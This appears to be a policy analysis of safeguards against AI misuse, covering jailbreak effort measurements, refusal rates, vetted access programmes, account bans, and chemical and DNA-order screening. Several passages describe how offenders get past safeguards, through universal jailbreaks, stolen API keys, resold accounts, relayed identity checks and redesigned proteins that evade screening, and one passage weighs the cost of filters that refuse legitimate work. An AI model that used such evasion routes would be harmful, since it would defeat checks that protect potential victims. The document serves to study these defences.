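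I think there is good evidence of friction, but weaker evidence that it is what holds novices back. The same forum users gave two other reasons why AI did little for beginners. You have to know some programming to notice when the code is wrong, and ready-made criminal scripts are already cheap or free. Either could keep a novice from getting much out of even an AI model with no safeguards. The disappointing reviews of Dark AI fit this explanation, although those products often ran on poor models.

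Prices might help separate these explanations. In 2023 one forum seller offered to make fake nudes of any woman for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough measure of how well guardrails work, since few people would pay for something a free chatbot would do on request. Competition and cheaper computing would also affect the price, so a fall wouldn't prove that guardrails had weakened.

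An update extends the data to 10 July 2026 and covers 175,290 threads, 575 of which were read closely. From January, large numbers of forum users began using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming for illegal businesses. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the companies' fairly successful efforts to stop them. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise.

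Anthropic has drawn a more alarming conclusion from its own investigations, that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Unlike the Cambridge researchers, it can see what people do with its model in private. The weak link between skill and risk among its banned accounts also fits this conclusion. But while one striking case can show that such attacks are possible, these cases are little help in estimating how often they happen. Hughes and colleagues also point to a rebuttal of Anthropic's report on AI-assisted espionage, which suggested that many of the attempts failed.

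The forum study has the opposite weakness. It covers forums that anyone can join and misses invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and states. People who have found a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that somebody would by now be selling tools or tutorials if the methods worked. That argument is reasonable for a trade that sells nearly everything as a service, but weaker for a gang that keeps its methods to itself.

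I would trust the Cambridge study on ordinary forum users up to mid-2026, but I would be much less confident about extending it to later models. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A novice who got past the safeguards on a model like that would need much less of the expertise that the forum users said they lacked.

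### Expert hours as a measure of effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort directly by timing experts who pose as attackers and try to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The experts used a publicly known method on the earlier system but had to invent a new one for the later system.

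The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In spring 2026, as The Decoder reports, it needed six hours to develop one that defeated all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. These three results come from different models and two kinds of misuse, so they don't establish a trend.

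Seven hours is a lot of work for someone acting on a whim but very little for an extortion gang. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But only the first person has to find the jailbreak. If 100 people share one that took seven hours to find, the effort averages about four minutes each. The time a developer takes to notice and fix a jailbreak therefore matters as much as the time it took to find. That is why the forum users' complaint that jailbreaks stop working within days is encouraging.

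The institute also found that its jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The safeguards add effort at the start, but an offender who gets past them has almost the full uplift. However, the test measures only whether the model complies, not whether a novice could understand or use the answer.

Protection varies widely between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models held up under the same test while the other two failed for less than $300 each. More capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute thinks the difference comes mostly from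 how much work the developer puts into its defences.

It also found that defences against biological misuse were much stronger than those against most other kinds, partly because companies build some filters solely to block it. Within a single category, models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. Users of open-weight models can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the filters.

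### Which offenders give up

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is nearly a fivefold improvement against someone who tries once. Against someone who keeps trying, the advantage shrinks. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting through at least once would be:

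| Attempts | Model refuses 59% | Model refuses 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 59% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 93% |

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. The company may also ban the account long before the thirtieth try. The later rows are therefore probably too pessimistic. Even so, you can't tell much from a refusal rate about how much crime a model prevents unless you also know how persistent its users are.

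Most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers probably belong in the top row. A plain refusal may be enough to stop them, at least if the alternatives are less convenient. Novices on cybercrime forums belong further down. They look for jailbreaks, but many seem to get frustrated. An extortion group can pay someone to keep trying, and much of what it wants is ordinary code that no filter should block. Hughes and colleagues are optimistic about guardrails but say that guardrails cannot deter motivated attackers.

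The would-be weapon maker is also motivated, but he may need help for longer. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial worked for up to eight weeks. If a jailbreak lasts only a week, someone who needs advice for eight weeks has to keep finding new ones, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice him. He could avoid this by collecting all his answers in one sitting, but a beginner can't predict what will go wrong in the lab.

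Companies have concentrated their efforts on model refusals and content filters. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is uncertain how much those safeguards obstruct a real novice, since most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little trouble with the safeguards they encountered.

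### The cost to legitimate users

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 105 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If the company makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the others, it blocks four more harmful requests and almost 20,000 more legitimate ones.

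Whether that is worth it depends on the harm. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Blocking does more good than harm when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*H* + *C*). If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That supports very cautious filters for weapons and much less cautious ones for petty fraud.

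*H* must be net of the help an offender could get from another model. Anthropic follows this logic in its rules for Fable 5, which aim to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but treat searches for easier ones as low-risk. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same logic. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

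Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware and allows benign work such as fixing known bugs. The two groups in between are "high-risk dual use", which includes the penetration testing that companies commission to check their own defences, and "low-risk dual use", which includes listing an organisation's internet-facing systems. Fable 5's filters aim to block all high-risk dual-use requests until Anthropic can better tell who is asking. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests as what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which is wider than for earlier models.

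Refusals and content filters hurt security professionals most, because they do many of the same things as attackers. This is awkward because they also run the layers of defence that protect companies from intrusion. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks with no obvious connection to security.

A filter that gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can block more misuse while refusing fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. The UK AI Security Institute says that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend. An image service loses very little by refusing to undress people in uploaded photographs, so xAI's slowness is hard to justify by the need to keep Grok useful.

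Better filters help less when the individual requests are harmless. A criminal business needs a website, a mailing tool and a customer database, just as a legitimate business does. Hughes and colleagues found that most of the forum users' successful work with AI was of this generic sort and required no jailbreak. A filter that judges each request separately can also miss a harmful project that consists largely of innocent-looking requests.

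The obvious response to offenders who split a project across several requests is to judge the requests together. OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards for Astra handle context from several conversations, and that it widened what its monitoring takes into account for users it considers high-risk. This should catch some projects that a single-request filter would miss. But it requires the company to keep and examine more of what its users write, and to decide which users to monitor more closely. And if an offender takes part of the work to a competitor, neither company sees the whole project.

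## Access controls, identity checks and account bans

A hired penetration tester and an intruder may send a model the same request, so access controls are based on the user rather than the request. People often conflate four of these controls, although they work quite differently.

A company can *withhold* a model from everyone outside the company. It can *release it to vetted users*, chosen for their work or their trustworthiness. It can open the model to everyone who passes an *identity check*. Or it can let almost anyone sign up, then *monitor accounts and ban* those that misuse the model.

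| Control | Effort | Risk | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Higher, until another model catches up | No change | Use another model, or wait |
| Vetted release | Higher for outsiders | Higher for insiders, whom the company can name | Take over a vetted user's access |
| Identity check | Slightly higher | Higher, if the name is real | Use someone else's identity or account |
| Monitoring and bans | Higher after a ban | Higher chance of discovery | Open new accounts or steal them |

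Withholding a model works only by making misuse take more effort, since an offender runs no risk by wanting a model he can't reach. An identity check works mostly by increasing the offender's risk, because scanning a passport takes only a few minutes but lets the company give the police a name. Monitoring is a weaker deterrent without an identity check, because the offender may lose only an account he can replace the same day.

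### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, eleven other organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

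Participants pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they send to the model and $125 per million it generates, though Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these charges. It also pledged $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access" and notes that it favours a few major technology companies. One reason to start with them is that a fix to Linux or iPhone software protects millions of people who will never use Mythos.

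How much of a head start this gave defenders depends on how far ahead the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, and exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to cause a crash or take control of the machine.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

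Mythos's seven-month lead over the trend doesn't mean defenders had seven months before offenders caught up, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 three months ahead of trend (1 to 5 months). On the central estimates, Mythos was therefore about four months of progress ahead of a model that anyone could sign up for, though the two intervals overlap. The gap between the help available to defenders and to offenders was probably wider, because offenders also had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

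Some reports suggested that there was no gap. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.5, matched Mythos. Epoch AI offers a plausible explanation: some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than Glasswing participants received, and both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. Newer, harder tests show a clear difference.

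The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also funded extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other participants were more enthusiastic. Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite human researchers, and Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

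Epoch AI concludes that the main advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. This helps because somebody has to check each report before fixing anything. Axios similarly suggests that the benefit depends on how well people direct the models and check their results.

The restriction on access to pre-release models seems to have held. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and obtained other companies' keys to existing models, but no pre-release model.

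The same report found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026. This is consistent with the restriction working, but the finding comes from Anthropic, which imposed the restriction, and covers only the activity it detected. The criminals in the report also did a lot of damage with weaker models, so many of them may not have needed Mythos.

### OpenAI's trusted access

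OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. In April, OpenAI announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, many times the number of participants in Glasswing.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example of how vetting changes what a model will do. When a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers help with detection instead. For a vetted user, the same model writes the attack and a server to test it on. If that user asks to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead.

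That last step is a legitimate test if the website's owner has agreed to it and a crime if not, so OpenAI relies on what it knows about the user and on monitoring afterwards. OpenAI still blocks even vetted users from stealing passwords or deploying malicious software.

In August, as Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*, reports, OpenAI introduced two tiers. OpenAI's help page sets out the terms as they stood in November:

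| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Reviewing code, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | Penetration testing, developing attacks to prove that a flaw is real |
| Specialist cyber models | No | Yes, with separate approval for the newest |
| Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Yes |

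Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which a thief can't copy over the internet. Nobody may resell the access or pass it on to customers. Users get fewer refusals only if they turn that setting on, and OpenAI can reject applicants who meet all the requirements.

The security key matters because every vetted account is worth stealing. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is then about 18% with 200 accounts and over 99% with 5,000. A large programme therefore has to assume that some offenders will get in, and it depends on noticing them quickly. The company can switch off a stolen account, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy of the model.

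### How bans work and fail

In the cases Anthropic describes, a filter, an internal investigation or an outside tip first draws attention to an account. In one case, a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots tweets about Kenyan politics. Investigators then look for other accounts that share the first one's infrastructure or habits, ban the whole group and write new detection rules based on what they learned. They often pass details to other companies and to the authorities.

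Early bans can stop an operation before it does much harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic banned the agency before the sites had built a real audience, but they might never have built one, since most of the influence operations in the report attracted few genuine readers.

Bans work badly against stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took such keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

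A stolen API key gets an attacker past several controls at once. The real customer has already passed any identity check, pays the bill and appears to be the attacker. One French-speaking attacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups, rotating among them so that his traffic blended in with their owners'. He broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets.

Part of the problem is that attacks can be fast. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A key that works for three weeks lasts far longer than such an attack, so monitoring has to catch the key within hours to protect the next victim.

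Banned users also come back. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request involving a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that secretly supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the linked accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

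The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, and had changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, but someone who did could use the same methods.

Some bans come after the AI has helped build a harmful tool. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build software that lets the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance, because the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model.

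### Resold accounts and borrowed identities

An identity check links an account to a person, but even a perfect check reveals nothing about the customers to whom that person resells access. One resold account in Anthropic's report, opened with a randomly generated email address, served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used Claude to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system.

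Identity checks can also pass the wrong person. The criminal who wanted a pre-release Claude model sent victims to fake verification pages that relayed a real company's identity check. The victims showed genuine documents, and the criminal captured the documents and the verified sessions. He also used automated tools to open verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. These were not AI companies, but an AI company using a similar check would face similar tricks.

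Anthropic may require identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. This spares most users the check, but offenders who give no such signs also avoid it.

Resale can help defenders when many offenders depend on one supplier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built, self-hosted AI for writing malicious software and phishing emails, but which ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's Gemini model. Google disabled the Xanthorox accounts and projects it could identify. Such a ban can disrupt every customer of a criminal service at once, at least until the seller finds new accounts or switches to another model.

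The market is also risky for its customers. Anthropic's report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly ran it on a different model. The group also used its software to steal buyers' own Anthropic logins, which it resold. If offenders learn to distrust resellers, they will need more time to get a good model, although some of the people cheated were presumably just looking for a discount.

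### Why a count of bans says little about prevented harm

Companies can easily count the accounts they ban, but they can't directly measure how much harm the bans prevent. That would require comparing what offenders did despite the bans with what they would have done without them, and nobody observes what they would have done.

The first difficulty with ban totals is that they count accounts, so they can greatly overstate or understate the number of people affected. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news, so banning all of them stopped at most one offender. In another case, a single relay account served more than a dozen people.

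Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts belonging to 100 offenders. If 60 open new accounts and 30 switch to another model, only 10 have stopped. The bans can still prevent harm if they delay the other 90 or leave them with a weaker model. One researcher used Anthropic's weakest models to plan experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, because filters on the stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that he got mostly clerical help, and much less uplift than a better model would have given.

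Offenders don't always need to switch models, because many already use more than one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

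OpenAI later banned the account. The ban would count as a success in a tally of bans, although the refusal had apparently failed to prevent the campaign. It may still have slowed the group's paperwork, but OpenAI also lost a source of information, because it had learned about the campaign from the status reports.

The harm is often uncertain too. OpenAI banned a network that used ChatGPT in a romance scam against Indonesian men. Judging by the scammers' messages, the network seemed to be making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify the figure. Even a correct figure would cover only what the scam earned before the ban, while the harm prevented depends on what it earned afterwards.

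A rising ban count could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. It also leaves out people who never tried because they might be banned. Tracking offenders instead of accounts would be more useful, because it would show how soon they returned, which model they used next and whether they completed the crime. Companies could assemble part of this record by sharing what they know about repeat offenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenyan case.

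### Do restrictions disarm defenders?

Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from attackers, but also from some of the people they attack. When OpenAI expanded its scheme, it argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, which chose its members by invitation. But OpenAI makes such decisions too. It reserves its most permissive models for approved organisations, and freelance testers can't apply for the Red tier.

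Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) take this objection further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that attackers can fail often and still profit from a few successes, because AI lets them try thousands of targets cheaply. They also argue that access controls stop being effective once someone leaks a model, reproduces it or publishes its weights. If defenders avoid building offensive tools in the meantime, they will be unprepared when attackers have them.

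Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if models anyone can download catch up with a company's own within months, the company can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it.

The usual argument for delaying attackers' access is that defenders can use the time. Software makers can find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix before most attackers have a model that could find the same flaw. Zhuo and colleagues don't really dispute this. They want defenders to build offensive AI but keep it inside audited test networks, then use what it learns to train purely defensive tools. This also restricts access, and they mainly object to developers who rely on safeguards and don't build such tools at all.

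The reply is strongest for widely used software with automatic updates, where one company's work protects nearly every user, and weaker for old equipment and small organisations that install updates late. Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Anthropic's report lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among the common methods of opportunistic criminals. Glasswing could temporarily increase the danger to organisations that take months to update, because it leads to more published patches than they can keep up with.

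Staged release should widen as soon as the main repairs are out, and it should reach the people who maintain neglected systems as well as the largest companies. Glasswing's growth from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 helps. But access alone won't be enough for an organisation with nobody to check and install the fixes.

The argument from time to repair applies poorly to biology, where nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, because a filter can't reliably distinguish a drug project from a weapons project. Restrictions in biology might have to last for years. They would also need to involve more than identity checks, since the researchers in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and some of them could have passed a check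 under their real names.

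## Controls on chemicals and DNA orders

A scientist who passes every identity check still has to buy the chemicals or DNA and have them sent to an address, and the seller can refuse the order.

Advice is hard to control because it is easy to copy. Many people can use the same jailbreak, and one model may answer what another refuses. Physical materials are easier to control because a parcel supplies only its recipient, and some materials come from only a few sellers. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call DNA synthesis a key choke point in AI-assisted protein engineering because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

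A seller can refuse to ship an order without knowing whether the buyer used an AI model, or which one, so this control still works if the buyer switches models.

Physical controls also become more valuable as models improve. In the earlier example of a three-step crime, the offender's chances of completing the steps were 50%, 10% and 50%. If a supplier's checks halve the chance of completing the first step, the overall chance of success without AI falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. If AI doubles the chance of completing the second step, the same checks cut the overall chance from 5% to 2.5%, which prevents twice as many crimes per hundred attempts.

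These controls work only if the offender needs something physical that is hard to get elsewhere. A chemical that thousands of shops sell to millions of people is a poor candidate for them. Someone making a deepfake or breaking into a network rarely has to buy anything a supplier could sensibly withhold, so the controls matter mostly for weapons.

### Evidence from methamphetamine

A precursor is a chemical used to make another substance. Most of the good evidence on precursor control comes from illegal drugs, because drug offences are common enough to count. Methamphetamine makers divert chemicals that are cheap and plentiful because the pharmaceutical industry uses them legally. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of Czech regulation, cites the International Narcotics Control Board's view that controlling this overlap between legal and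 illegal trade is among the most valuable ways to reduce supply.

In mid-1995 the US government shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects of the shutdown in *The War on Drugs*.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
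| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The closure convincingly explains these changes, because the price would have fallen if users had simply lost interest. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, points out that real evidence about attempts to disrupt drug supply is rare. But Dobkin and Nicosia used data only from California, as *Precursor to crime* notes, so the figures may not hold for other states.

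The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were approaching theirs within eighteen. Even a temporary effect can prevent a good deal of harm. If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the closure prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

Later laws targeted small producers, who bought cold medicines from pharmacies and extracted the precursor. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found that limits on pharmacy sales reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. They found no change in consumption or drug arrests, which suggests that users switched to methamphetamine from out of state.

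Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that made these medicines prescription-only. They compared the state with a weighted mix of other states to estimate what would have happened without the law. The number of small laboratories fell, but they found no effect on the price of methamphetamine, and they too concluded that production may move elsewhere.

These laws may have done some good even if people used just as much of the drug, because home laboratories catch fire and contaminate houses. D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, also found that crime fell by 0.2 to 0.3% for each 1% fall in the number of laboratories. At that rate, a 36% fall in laboratories would mean roughly a tenth less crime.

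That is hard to reconcile with unchanged consumption. D'Este's explanation is that the retail market is unusually segmented and that the restrictions kept some users from moving on to heavier drug abuse. This could be true of people around home laboratories even if statewide figures barely changed. But the estimate depends on separating the effect of the laboratories from other changes in those places, so it deserves less confidence than the fall in the number of laboratories.

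The 1995 closure had a large effect because two companies provided much of the supply and both were shut down at once. The effect faded because demand remained and higher prices rewarded anyone who found another source. Pharmacy limits hindered people who made the drug at home, but not the large producers who could supply the same customers.

Unlike a drug producer, someone trying to make a biological weapon alone has no paying customers and probably no established black market to turn to. An eighteen-month delay could outlast his determination or give the police time to find him. But he may need only one successful order, while a drug producer has to keep buying precursors. Cutting off half of the supply, a major success against methamphetamine, would therefore be a poor result against a weapon that could start an epidemic.

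### Explosives precursors in the EU

Bomb-making instructions were available long before chatbots, so governments have had to control the ingredients. Under EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy or possess certain chemicals above set concentrations. A member state can license individuals to have some of these chemicals at higher concentrations, but must first consider why the applicant wants the chemical, whether something safer would do, how it will be stored and whether the applicant has a criminal record.

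Other chemicals stay on open sale, but sellers must watch for suspicious purchases of both these and restricted chemicals, such as one by a customer who can't explain what the product is for. Shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours. When a business buys a restricted chemical, the seller must check the business's identity, its trade and how it intends to use the chemical.

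In Clarke's terms, the licence raises the effort and the report raises the risk. A customer may never find out that a shop has reported him, so reports deter people only if they know that shops make them. But a report can still lead the police to someone who wasn't deterred.

It is very hard to tell how many bombings such rules prevent, because bombings are rare. Suppose a country has twenty bombings with home-made explosives in the five years before a new rule and ten in the five years after. If the rule had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Attempts at biological weapons are even rarer. If they averaged one a decade without controls, there would still be a 37% chance of a decade with none.

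Counting reports doesn't solve the problem, and neither does counting bans. Reports could rise simply because shop staff have become more nervous.

Evaluators can get much better evidence on whether the control operates as intended. By sending undercover buyers to 100 randomly chosen shops, they can estimate the refusal rate to within about ten percentage points. Court records from failed plots can show whether trouble getting materials delayed the plotters or exposed them. Neither measures how many attacks the rules prevented, since a bomber who can't get the ingredients may choose another weapon. But if most shops sell to the undercover buyers, the rules are probably preventing very little.

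### How suppliers check a DNA order

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. A supplier can check what the customer has ordered and who the customer is.

Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match is only a warning, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the US framework then in force let suppliers exempt matching sequences with no known role in causing disease or poisoning.

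A supplier can't tell from the sequence why somebody wants it. A vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner might place the same order, so the supplier also has to confirm that the customer is real, works somewhere that does this kind of research and has a legitimate use for the product.

Each check makes the other less burdensome. If the software flags 1% of 100,000 orders, the customers behind those 1,000 orders have to explain themselves, and the rest do little more than show who they are. Without the software, a supplier would have to question every customer or trust them all. The customer check is weakest against a scientist with a real job and a plausible project, like some of those in Anthropic's biology cases, because he could answer most of the questions truthfully.

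### AI-redesigned proteins

The effectiveness of physical controls depends partly on which model the offender used, because AI can help an offender evade the sequence check. DNA carries the instructions for proteins, and two proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job. Protein-design software can propose versions of a known toxin that a program trained to recognise the original may miss.

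Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well DNA suppliers' screening tools detect redesigned variants of proteins of concern. The Microsoft-led team generated the variants with freely available design software, and thousands got through. The team then worked with the industry to develop and install patches.

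In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reports for the engineering site GlobalSpec. These were the sequences that computers predicted were most likely to work like the original protein, but it is unclear how many actually would. If most wouldn't, the original gap in screening and the 3% that the tools still missed are both less serious than they sound.

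The repair is also encouraging because the makers of screening software can send an update to every supplier that uses it. The researchers had repairs in place before they published the problem, as security researchers try to do with software flaws.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four repaired tools. Two detected the redesigned sequences robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz, who is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and worked on the 2025 study, still considers it urgent to develop other screening methods.

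A database can list only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The Science Media Centre asked outside experts about the 2025 study, and one said that predicting dangerous proteins that don't yet exist is a significant challenge for the future. Software that predicts what a protein does, instead of checking what it resembles, might help, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, at least at first.

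NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks the sequence and structure of AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could then see that a design came from AI, which would help with tracing, but only if the design software had added the watermark. Watermarking therefore has the same weakness as refusals, because it depends on which model someone uses. A supplier can't treat an unmarked order as safe.

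### How consistently suppliers screen

Even good screening software has no effect at a company that doesn't use it. In 2006 journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of a dangerous virus's DNA and had it delivered to a home address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says the controversy may have helped push governments and companies towards screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) similarly describes American practice as a series of reactions to events, starting with voluntary screening software in the mid-2000s.

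Voluntary screening left large gaps. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped DNA that should have raised questions. The buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers, so the 36 might not all have shipped to just anyone. Still, the result suggests that a screening policy often fails to stop a worrying order.

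*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

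If the second target applies to the companies that screen, 72% of all companies (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. That would be much better than 2 out of 38, but more than a quarter would still miss it. The figures count companies rather than orders, so the share of orders caught could be higher if the large suppliers screen well.

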